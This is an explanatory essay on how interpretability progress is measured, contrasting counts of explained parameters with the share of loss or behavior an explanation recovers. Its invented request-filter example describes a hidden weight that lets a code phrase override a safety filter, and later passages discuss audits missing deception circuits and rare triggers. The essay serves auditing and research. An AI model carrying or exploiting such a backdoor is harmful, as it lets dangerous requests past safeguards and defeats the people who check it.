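# Counting interpretable parameters versus measuring the behavior they account for

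## What it means to say that part of a model is explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal numbers and operations produce its outputs. Researchers and companies sometimes report their progress on a model as the percentage of it that is interpretable. That percentage can refer to either a share of the model's parts or a share of what the model does. In one commercial model, the two figures differ by a factor of about twenty, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge how safe a model is.

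### Parameters, activations, layers and loss

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers in the chain that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Most parameters are weights. If the weight between two units is 3, the network multiplies the first unit's value by 3 and adds the result to the second's. Activations are the values that pass through the chain as the network processes a particular text, so they change with each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output.

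Networks arrange those steps in layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running list of activations that the next layer reads. The final state is therefore the sum of the encoded input and everything that each head and MLP has added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, sets out (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This is why we can speak of one component's contribution, although the contributions are not independent, because later components compute from what earlier ones added.

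A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average over a body of text of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The loss on a token is 0 nats if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if it gave it 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters that reached a loss of 2.71 nats. This is the same uncertainty as choosing at random among about 15 equally likely tokens, a number called the perplexity. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

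### What researchers accept as an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making to the extent that knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions.

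An explanation has to be short as well as accurate. The complete list of a model's weights describes its behavior perfectly, but it is too long for anyone to use. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) puts a 7-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, at 56 billion bits, and human reading speed at roughly 4 billion bits a year. At that speed, reading the weights once would take about 14 years without sleep.

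The simplest kind of explanation is a label, a phrase for what a component responds to. Barez and colleagues would call a neuron a "blue" neuron if it is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if raising or lowering its value also pushes the model's output toward or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons fail this test because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often label features instead, which are patterns across many neurons. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A clear label is weak evidence by itself, since a feature can make sense to a person without the model using it that way later in its computation.

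A program is a stricter kind of explanation, because someone can run it in place of the component. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded the attention patterns of heads in several models, which show where in a text each head attends. They then had a language model write Python functions to reproduce those patterns from the text alone. The best program for each head had an average overlap with the real patterns of 69% in the small model GPT-2 and 79% in the larger Llama-3B. The programs replaced only the attention patterns and kept the weights that determine what a head copies from the places it attends to, so even a perfect program of this kind explains only part of a head. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) similarly translates whole transformers into a small programming language. In a program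 extracted from a transformer that copies strings, for example, the first line selects the position just before the current one.

Researchers also trace circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce some behavior. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it should predict C. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, another head uses that information to find C and predict it. These two kinds of head are enough to produce the behavior in a two-layer model without MLPs. Larger models are messier, and their survey reports that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behavior it is supposed to explain.

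*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that neurons, features and circuits are different objects of explanation. So if one team has labels for 60% of a model's features and another has programs for 60% of its heads, the two percentages measure different things.

### Parameter share and behavior share

The parameter share is the fraction of a model's parameters that belong to parts someone has explained. The behavior share is the fraction of the model's performance or output that the explained parts account for, by some stated measure. The two shares do not necessarily rise together.

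Suppose a network with 100 weights screens requests. Each of its ten inputs is 0 or 1 and marks some property of the request. Ninety weights connect the inputs to nine hidden units, nine more connect the hidden units to a single score, and the last connects the tenth input directly to the score. The network refuses the request if the score is above zero and complies if it is below zero.

Suppose researchers have explained 95 of the network's 100 weights and found that together they add up signs of danger in the request. Four of the other five are too small ever to change a decision. The fifth is a direct weight of −40 from the tenth input, which is 1 when the request contains a code phrase. The hidden units can move the score by at most 10 in either direction. So when the code phrase is present, the score is at most 10 − 40 = −30, and the network complies regardless of what the other 99 weights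 contribute.

The parameter share is 95%. In a test of 10,000 requests, ten contain the code phrase, and four of those ten are dangerous. The explained weights alone give the same decision as the full network on 9,996 requests, or 99.96%. On the four dangerous requests with the code phrase, they predict refusal, but the full network complies. If the concern is dangerous requests getting past the filter, those four are the decision-relevant behavior, meaning the part of the output that settles the choice someone cares about. The behavior share on those four is zero.

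A second team that had explained only the direct weight would have a parameter share of 1%. It could not predict decisions on ordinary requests, but it would predict all ten decisions on requests with the code phrase, where the first team gets six. Parameter share and the share of code-phrase decisions predicted therefore rank the teams in opposite orders. The example is designed to make the gap as wide as possible and is not evidence that training often produces such a weight. It shows that a small opaque remainder (the part left unexplained) can have a large effect, and that a behavior share can look excellent when it averages over the wrong requests.

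Behavior share also depends on the measure used, and three are common. Loss recovered is how much of the gap in loss between a deliberately damaged baseline and the original model a partly replaced model closes. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in a model's internal activations that a reconstruction reproduces, so it measures behavior only indirectly. Ablation fidelity is how closely a model keeps its original outputs when researchers ablate (remove or overwrite with an uninformative value) everything they consider unimportant.

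Choices within a single measure also affect the result. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their small model into simple pieces and compared the reconstructed model with the original at earlier points in its training. With every piece switched on, the reconstruction performed as well as the original had 82% of the way through training, but this fell to 8% when they used only those of the same pieces that scored above 0.5 for importance on each input.

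### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be explained

The discussion so far concerns models examined after training. The alternative is to build interpretable parts in from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a model intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. An explanation made after training usually relies on an approximation. For instance, a sparse autoencoder does not reproduce a model's activations exactly, so an explanation based on it can fail to match the model where the reconstruction is inaccurate.

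Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe one such design from their company, Guide Labs, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They replace the usual route from the model's last internal state to its output with a module of concepts. The module computes how active each concept is and rebuilds the internal state as a weighted sum of concept vectors. Only this rebuilt state reaches the output, so the score of each candidate token is a sum with one term per concept. Some concepts have human labels, such as "legal" or "apology", from annotated training data. The model learns others without labels, and the training objective fits those to what the labelled concepts don't capture.

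Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a released model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 discovered concepts, and a residual for what neither set captures. The residual is a side channel, meaning that information can reach the output through it without passing through the interpretable concepts. Gao and colleagues still class such hybrid designs as intrinsically interpretable, but note that these designs trade some fidelity of structure for performance.

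Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the model's concept module holds 4% of the parameters. On a held-out validation set, Guide Labs measured over 84% of the contribution to the model's token-level output as coming from that module. Both figures can be correct, but most of the other 96% of the parameters belong to an ordinary transformer. That transformer computes the internal state that determines which concepts become active, and a readable module at the end does not explain how it does so.

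### From a percentage to a claim about risk

If a developer announces that a model is "90% interpretable", a regulator or customer may well conclude that at most a tenth of the danger is left. That is true only if harmful behavior is spread evenly over whatever the 90% is a share of, and if someone has examined the explained nine tenths and found them harmless. The invented network shows how badly the first assumption can fail. As for the second, explaining a part of a model doesn't show that it is harmless. A weight that lets a code phrase override a filter is just as dangerous after someone explains it, until someone removes it.

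Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. The other 70% may still contain one. They advise auditors to state their coverage and limit their claims to it. For example, an auditor could report finding no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than reporting that the model has no deception circuit.

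Readers can do some of this work themselves, starting by checking what the figure is a fraction of. Guide Labs' 84% is a share of contributions to token scores, not of decisions. It includes both discovered and labelled concepts, so the share from concepts that a person named in advance may be much lower. Parameter counts need the same check. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition excludes the embedding matrices, which translate between tokens and activations and hold more than half of the model's 67 million parameters.

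The figure also depends on which inputs it was measured on. A validation set is a sensible choice for a claim about ordinary text. Someone worried about rare triggers needs inputs chosen to set them off, since an average over 10,000 requests can hide the results on the four that contain a trigger.

The baseline is easier to overlook, but without comparing replacement with deletion, researchers can mistake heads that hardly matter for heads they understand. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in three models with their programs, which raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, or about 0.15 nats. They also tried setting the same heads to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did more damage than the programs at every level they tested, which is evidence for the programs. In the third model, TinyLlama, deletion and replacement were indistinguishable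 up to roughly a quarter of the heads. The researchers think the heads they replaced first were close to removable anyway.

Finally, the unexplained part may be noise or a mechanism that nobody has found yet, and its size does not show which. When Guide Labs removed the residual altogether, performance on several standard benchmark tasks changed only a little, which is good evidence that the model does not need the residual for those tasks. The residual could still determine whether the model complies with or refuses some narrow set of requests, and the benchmarks would not detect this unless they happened to include those requests.

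## How to count interpretable parameters

The share of a model's parameters that have been explained depends on what qualifies a parameter as explained and which parameters belong in the total. It also depends on whether researchers count every parameter once, count only those in use on a given input, or give large parameters more weight. In one small language model, these choices change a single layer's share from 25% to 8.5%, although researchers' understanding of the model stays the same.

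### The case for counting

A model's parameters are a finite list that doesn't change with the input, so a count doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right test inputs. In the request filter invented earlier, a single weight of −40 lets a code phrase override everything else. A tester who never types the code phrase will never see that weight's effect. Someone working through the list of 100 weights will eventually reach it, and until then it counts as unexplained.

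This advantage is greatest when the explained pieces and the leftover add up exactly to the original weights, because then no mechanism can be left out of the count. Sparse autoencoders don't provide this guarantee, since their features may not reflect a weight that matters only on texts unlike their training data. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves, is the main attempt to account for all of them.

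### Splitting a weight matrix into simple pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of their 67-million-parameter model into rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector U and a row vector V. For example, U = (1, 2) and V = (3, 0) give a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (6, 0). On the input (2, 5), this matrix computes a single number, 3×2 + 0×5 = 6, and outputs 6 times U, or (6, 12). So a subcomponent responds to only one direction in its input and pushes the output along only one direction.

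The full matrix is then

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ (Delta) is whatever the subcomponents leave over. The sum is exact by definition. Delta can be as complicated as the original matrix, so the researchers add a training penalty that keeps it small. They also allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because networks can pack more mechanisms into a matrix than it has dimensions.

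A matrix has infinitely many splits of this kind. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of a piece that passes on the first input and a piece that passes on the second, but it is also the sum of a piece that responds to the two inputs added together and a piece that responds to their difference. To choose among the splits, Bushnaq and colleagues use causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token position. Removing a subcomponent wholly or partly should leave the model's output unchanged if g is 0, whereas a subcomponent with a g of 1 is necessary. A separate neural network, trained along with the subcomponents, predicts these values from the model's activations.

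During training, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the subcomponent's importance and r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.4 can drop to 0.4 of its strength, and one with g = 0 can vanish. They draw some values of r at random and search for others that change the output as much as possible, and they train the decomposition to match the original output in both cases. Delta always has an importance of 0, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output even when delta is removed. Another penalty lowers the importance values so that few subcomponents are in use at once. A final penalty applies to subcomponents that are important very often, which favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

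Bushnaq and colleagues show why the method needs masks as well as pieces that sum to the original weights. Suppose we invent a separate piece for every training text, each chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself. We then add one more piece, equal to the original weights minus all the others, and declare it unimportant everywhere. The pieces sum exactly to the weights and only one is in use at a time, but the result is a lookup table that explains nothing about the model. The masks rule this out by requiring that unimportant pieces can be removed or left in, in any combination, because leaving in the pieces for other texts would wreck the output. The exact sum guarantees that the pieces account for all the weights, but evidence that they are real has to come from the removal tests, which the actual decomposition passes only up to a point.

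### What the counts are shares of

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices. After training, 9,972 of them were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above zero, which is 2.1% of those alive, or 0.5% of the 38,912.

The figure of 205 subcomponents is the main appeal, because someone explaining a single prediction can study a few hundred simple pieces instead of 28 million weights. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 of them hold between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the weights in the decomposed matrices.

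However, the saving applies to only one input at a time. All the alive subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so a complete description is about as long as the original matrices. Finding which 205 matter on a new text also requires running the network that predicts causal importance. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, that network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain, and nobody has decomposed it.

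The total is just as open to choice. The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which has 38.6 million parameters, so it covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, or 42%. The model uses this matrix both to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. If it used a separate matrix for each, as many models do, the total would be about 106 million and the same decomposition would cover only 27%.

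The unit of counting matters too. Suppose someone fully explained the second of the model's four layers. All four have the same number of parameters, but that layer has far fewer alive subcomponents than the others. Its share of the model would be:

| Unit of counting | Second layer | Whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 7.1 million | 66.9 million | 10.6% |
| Parameters in the decomposed matrices | 7.1 million | 28.3 million | 25% |
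| Alive subcomponents | 848 | 9,972 | 8.5% |
| Subcomponents in use at a token position | 18.9 | 205 | 9.2% |

Even the number of live subcomponents depends on a cut-off. In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once in a million tokens, and got 6,500–7,000. That experiment also provides the best evidence that such counts reflect something about the model. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many slots, and the number alive hardly changed. When they ran the same check on transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a large set of rarely active features, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

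The number of subcomponents can be stable across runs even when the subcomponents themselves change. When the researchers reran the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.51 for the V vectors, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) cite these figures in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* and note that a mismatch can have several causes. Until someone determines which causes apply, a claim like "we have explained 60% of the subcomponents" describes only one run.

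Vigouroux and Sharkey's own results also weaken the claim that counting doesn't depend on inputs. They decompose a model only with respect to a chosen set of texts and let Delta hold everything else. For the same four-layer model, they found 77 subcomponents when the texts were two lines of Python and 1,638 when they were CSS code, compared with 9,972 for general text. In all three cases the subcomponents and Delta sum exactly to the original weights, but with the two Python lines, Delta contains nearly the whole model. Although the weights are the same for any input, the chosen texts determine which parts of them count as in use, and a mechanism that never acts on those texts ends up in Delta.

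### When a piece counts as explained

Decomposing 28 million parameters does not by itself explain them. The loosest standard would count any subcomponent with a sensible label. Many in the model's second layer have one. For example, one is active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". But Bushnaq and colleagues also found two that mostly respond to tokens near the start of a text, and a count of labels would include both even though the automatic labelling seems to have missed this role.

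Intruder detection is a somewhat stricter standard. A language model is given several excerpts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1, their subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features. Passing this test shows that a subcomponent responds to a coherent kind of text, but not what it does with that text. Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete because they traced how strongly subcomponents influence one another without working out the function that connects them.

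Under the most demanding standard, a piece of a model counts as interpretable only if researchers can predict what happens when they rewire it. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of subcomponents that seemed to store how Python programmers abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is excellent evidence about four subcomponents, which hold roughly 11,000 numbers, or about 0.01% of the 85 million parameters outside the model's embeddings. A developer using this standard would report a tiny share of the model as interpretable, but could report a large share of the same model by using labels instead.

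### From toy models to one matrix of a large model

This line of work began in January 2025, when Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a network's weights be split into simple pieces that sum to the original weights, with only a few pieces needed on any input. Each piece spanned the entire network, so it took up as much memory as the network itself. They tested the method only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and they did not decompose biases, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by its weights.

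In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importance. These changes reduced the compute the method needed and made it less sensitive to its settings, though the experiments still used toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then recovered the two steps of the induction circuit in a toy transformer and found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" in GPT-2 small. The 67-million-parameter model of April 2026 was the first language model to be fully decomposed this way, apart from its embeddings.

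In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that their decomposition works in Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The result covers one attention matrix from one layer, so 8 billion is the size of the whole model rather than the part they decomposed. The only model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, where they used 442,368 components for 72 matrices.

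Cao and colleagues tie each component to a feature in the model's activations, which switches the component on and off. This seems to help a great deal. On the Qwen matrix, their components scored 0.57 in intruder detection, while those from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 0.22, close to guessing. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, but they also tried cut-offs more favorable to the older method, and it stayed near chance. However, they dropped the requirement that the components sum to the weights. Their components only have to reproduce the matrix's output on the training text. When they tried adding the requirement back, the effects were mixed or negative. So the method that works on larger models no longer accounts for all of the weights, which is what made counting parameters attractive.

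Cao and colleagues also fix the average number of active components at 32 per matrix before training starts, whereas the 205 in the earlier work resulted from a penalty. The 32 is therefore not a finding about how many mechanisms a matrix uses.

An explanation with few components can still be large, because an ordinary rank-one component connects to almost every input and output of its matrix, and a few of these can involve thousands of connections. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore count connections as well as components. They approximate a matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, and each nonzero entry is one connection. As a control, they also factored matrices exactly, without requiring zeros. These factors compute exactly what the original matrix does, but exact factoring alone did not account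 for the smaller number of connections needed to reproduce a behavior. Two descriptions of a model can therefore compute the same thing and give different counts.

### The same model with a hundred times as many weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it with about 331 million. The rewriting replaces chains of matrices with their products and adds no new abilities.

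The simplest chain leads from the current token straight to the output. The model turns each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary into a list of 256 activations, then turns those activations into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Each step uses a matrix of 4,096 × 256 weights, for a total of 2.1 million. Multiplying the two matrices gives a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, almost 17 million, in which each number is the amount by which one token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. Turner and colleagues call the entries of such tables virtual weights. They built tables for every path through the model, including paths through its four attention heads and through the 4,096 features of a transcoder that replaces the MLP. The transcoder only approximates the MLP, so they keep its error as a separate correction, which is not counted in the 331 million.

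Virtual weights are easier to interpret than the original weights because each connects two things that a person can name, or at least try to name. Counting them also gives a very different parameter share. Explaining every virtual weight on the direct path, including those for a token's position in the text, would cover 21 million weights, or 6% of the rewritten model. But the two matrices that produce the direct path hold 73% of the original parameters. Counting all 73% as explained would be too generous, because the other paths also use those matrices and the original parameters can't be divided among the paths.

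Many virtual weights are side effects. The model has to represent 4,096 tokens with 256 activations, so adjusting one connection changes others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. For instance, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training text.

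They use two measures to find such weights. Effectiveness is roughly how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, in nats. For a virtual weight w that feeds a single logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is how active the weight's source is and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. Take a weight of 1 whose source is fully active on 1% of tokens, where the target has a probability of 0.5. Its effectiveness is ½ × 1 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125 nats. If another weight is five times larger but its target has a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness is about 0.000000125 nats, ten thousand times less. Size is therefore a poor guide to importance, since a large weight can push toward a token that the rest of the model has already ruled out.

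Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove the weight, so it is positive if the weight improves predictions. The same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. If a weight of 1 raises a token's probability to 0.5, removing it raises the loss by 0.62 nats when that token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 nats when it isn't. The weight is helpful overall only if the token is correct more than 38% of the time.

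Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which the researchers round up to 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by size raised the loss far more at every level of removal. But large weights are sometimes informative. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the pieces of Chinese characters that it helps to predict.

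Keeping 15% of the 331 million virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times as many weights as the original model has, so the explanation isn't short. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, badly hurt the model's performance. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would be nearly 160 million in the whole model, though many of these help only slightly. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, which is still nearly three times the original parameter count. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates don't account for the effects of removing many weights together.

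Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units more than the model. Describing a model can take many weights if the units are individual tokens but few if they are, say, languages or parts of speech, and they suspect that better units would allow a much shorter description. They may well be right, but then a parameter share can change because someone found better units for describing the same computation.

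Weighting each parameter by its effectiveness would at least prevent credit for explaining weights that do nothing. But the researchers had to measure effectiveness on text, about 537 million tokens from the training data. Roughly 16 million virtual weights scored exactly zero, and the score can't distinguish a weight that never matters from one whose trigger didn't appear in that text. A weighted count can therefore miss rare triggers, like any other test.

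## How to measure the share of loss an explanation recovers

A parameter count does not measure how much of a model's behavior the explained parts account for. Researchers measure this by running the model with only those parts in place and checking how much worse it predicts text. They usually report the result as loss recovered, a percentage where 0% matches a wrecked version of the model and 100% matches the original. This percentage takes little compute to calculate and tends to be high. In the four-layer model whose weights Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the subcomponents that matter on each input recover 97% of the loss, but with only those switched on, the model predicts text no better than it did 12% of the way through its training.

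### The formula and the procedure

The formula compares three losses:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − replaced loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The replaced loss is the model's loss after researchers replace some of its activations or weights with a reconstruction. If the baseline loss is 10 nats, the original loss is 2 and the replaced loss is 3, the score is (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%.

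*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation for a sparse autoencoder, which takes three runs of the model over the same text. The first run leaves the model unchanged. The second replaces the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the later layers compute from that. The third replaces them with zeros to give the baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, none of them from the autoencoder's training text, since testing on familiar text could overstate its performance. It also excludes padding, the filler tokens that lengthen short passages, from the average.

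*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the same formula in a form that is easier to reason with:

loss recovered = 1 − (replaced loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The top of this fraction is the damage done by the replacement, and the bottom is the gap between the baseline loss and the original loss. Anyone who knows the gap can convert a score back into damage. A score of 98% over a gap of 10 nats leaves 0.2 nats of damage. If deleting a single attention head raises the loss by only 0.05 nats, a score of 80% for that head leaves 0.01 nats, a twentieth as much damage despite the lower score. Scores for different parts of a model are therefore not comparable unless the gaps are known too. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq complains that papers don't always report the original loss and the baseline,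 and that the numbers can be hard to find even when they do.

Scores can also fall below 0% or above 100%. A negative score means the replaced model predicts worse than the baseline. A score above 100% means it predicts better than the original, which can happen if the replacement leaves out weights that made the original's predictions worse.

The meaning of the score also depends on what researchers swap in. When they swap in an autoencoder's reconstruction, every feature contributes to the score, including unlabelled and mislabelled ones. The score therefore measures the reconstruction, and is at best an upper limit on what the labels explain. Hayes and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect, because the programs they swapped in were themselves the explanation.

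### Choosing the baseline

Zeroing the activations is the usual baseline for sparse autoencoders, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for them, uses it too. This baseline is very easy to beat when the zeros replace the residual stream, the running list of activations that every later layer reads. Later layers then receive nothing that the earlier layers computed, and the model can do worse than uniform guessing by being confident about the wrong tokens. A reply to Bushnaq gives 13 nats as a plausible loss after such an ablation, whereas uniform guessing over 50,277 tokens has a loss of 10.83. In the reply's example, the autoencoder raises the loss from 2 nats to 3, but still scores 10/11, or about 91%.

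Mean ablation instead sets the activations to their average over many texts. This keeps whatever is the same on every input, so it usually raises the loss less than zeroing does and gives a lower score. The score still depends on how the later layers respond to an average that may never occur on real text.

Two other baselines don't require altering the model. For uniform guessing, the loss is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Unigram prediction assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text, so it ignores context but still reflects that "the" is more common than "utensil". A model's improvement over uniform guessing therefore includes the gain from word frequency alone, and measuring against a unigram baseline excludes that gain.

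Using a little context recovers even more of the loss. According to *Dmitry's Koan*, counts of which tokens follow short sequences of up to three or four tokens explain almost all of the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model when the baseline is a transformer with random weights. Someone could program such a table by hand on a personal computer, and it would score extremely well without explaining anything that makes the large model worth studying.

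*Causal scrubbing*, a method that tests explanations by swapping in activations from other inputs, uses a baseline that does worse than guessing. The researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs and compute the loss of the model's unchanged predictions. Suppose a model classifies inputs into two equally common classes and always gives the right one a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01 nats. After shuffling, half of its predictions are confidently wrong, and the loss rises to about 2.31. Giving each class a probability of 0.5 yields a loss of 0.69, which counts as recovering 70% of the loss. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, including its mistakes. They also warn that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

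The effect of the baseline is easiest to see when the replaced model is held fixed. The four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71 nats, which rises to 2.94 when only the subcomponents with an importance above zero stay switched on. This increase of 0.23 nats is the same for every baseline. In the table below, the losses for zeroed activations and for token frequencies are assumed values, and the other two are real.

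| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed activations (assumed) | 13 | 97.8% |
| Uniform guessing | 10.83 | 97.2% |
| Token frequencies (assumed) | 7.5 | 95.2% |
| The same model 8% of the way through training | 3.02 | 26% |

The first three scores are close together because all three baselines are far worse than any working language model. The same subcomponents recover only a quarter of the loss when measured against the last baseline, which is a working but half-finished model.

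### From loss to training compute

An alternative that needs no baseline is pretraining compute recovered, the percentage of the original model's training compute needed to reach the replaced model's loss. To calculate it, researchers record the original model's loss on held-out text throughout training, find the point where it equaled the replaced model's loss, and divide the compute used up to that point by the total.

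Bushnaq and colleagues trained their model for 100,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 52 billion tokens. A figure of 11.8% corresponds to the model after roughly 11,800 steps and 6 billion tokens. They reported the losses and compute shares below for several ways of switching subcomponents off. The loss recovered is calculated from these losses, with uniform guessing as the baseline.

| What stays switched on | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
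|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Delta | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 96.6% | 9.4% |
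| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

Loss recovered, the usual scale, varies by less than four percentage points among the six replacements, and all of them look nearly complete on it. Compute recovered falls from 82.4% to 8.0% across the same replacements.

The best of them removes only Delta. This raises the loss by 0.01 nats, which is just 0.1% of the gap to uniform guessing but returns the model to the loss it had 82.4% of the way through training. That test keeps every subcomponent switched on at once, so 82.4% is the wrong figure to quote for an explanation. With only the roughly 205 subcomponents in use at a typical position switched on, the figure is 11.8%.

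The gap between 82.4% and 11.8% comes entirely from switching off subcomponents that the method rated as having no importance for the given input. Together they account for 0.22 nats of loss. Some of the ratings may be wrong. Thousands of contributions, each too small to matter alone, may also add up.

### Why the last hundredths of a nat are expensive

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how a language model's loss falls as developers spend more compute. A common form is

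L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows by the same factor. Suppose ten times the compute halves it. Starting from 8 nats above the floor, the first tenfold increase saves 4 nats, the second saves 2, the third 1 and the fourth half a nat. The fourth costs a thousand times as much compute as the first and saves an eighth as much loss.

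Bushnaq calls a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Measured in training compute, the first could undo most of a training run, and the second only a brief early stretch. Loss recovered treats the two rises as equal if the gap between the baseline loss and the model's original loss is the same in both cases.

The losses in the table above also lie on the original model's training curve, so they show how much compute each improvement took. Between 8.0% and 11.8% of the way through training, reducing the loss by 0.01 nats took about 0.5% of the total compute. The same reduction took about 1.5% between 11.8% and 26.9%, and 4.6% between 26.9% and 82.4%. The final 0.01 nats took 17.6%, but that rate is rough because the losses are rounded to two decimals and the true difference could be anything up to 0.02 nats.

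If a scaling law fits a model well, it also gives a direct conversion from loss to compute:

compute recovered = ((original loss − E) / (replaced loss − E))^(1/α)

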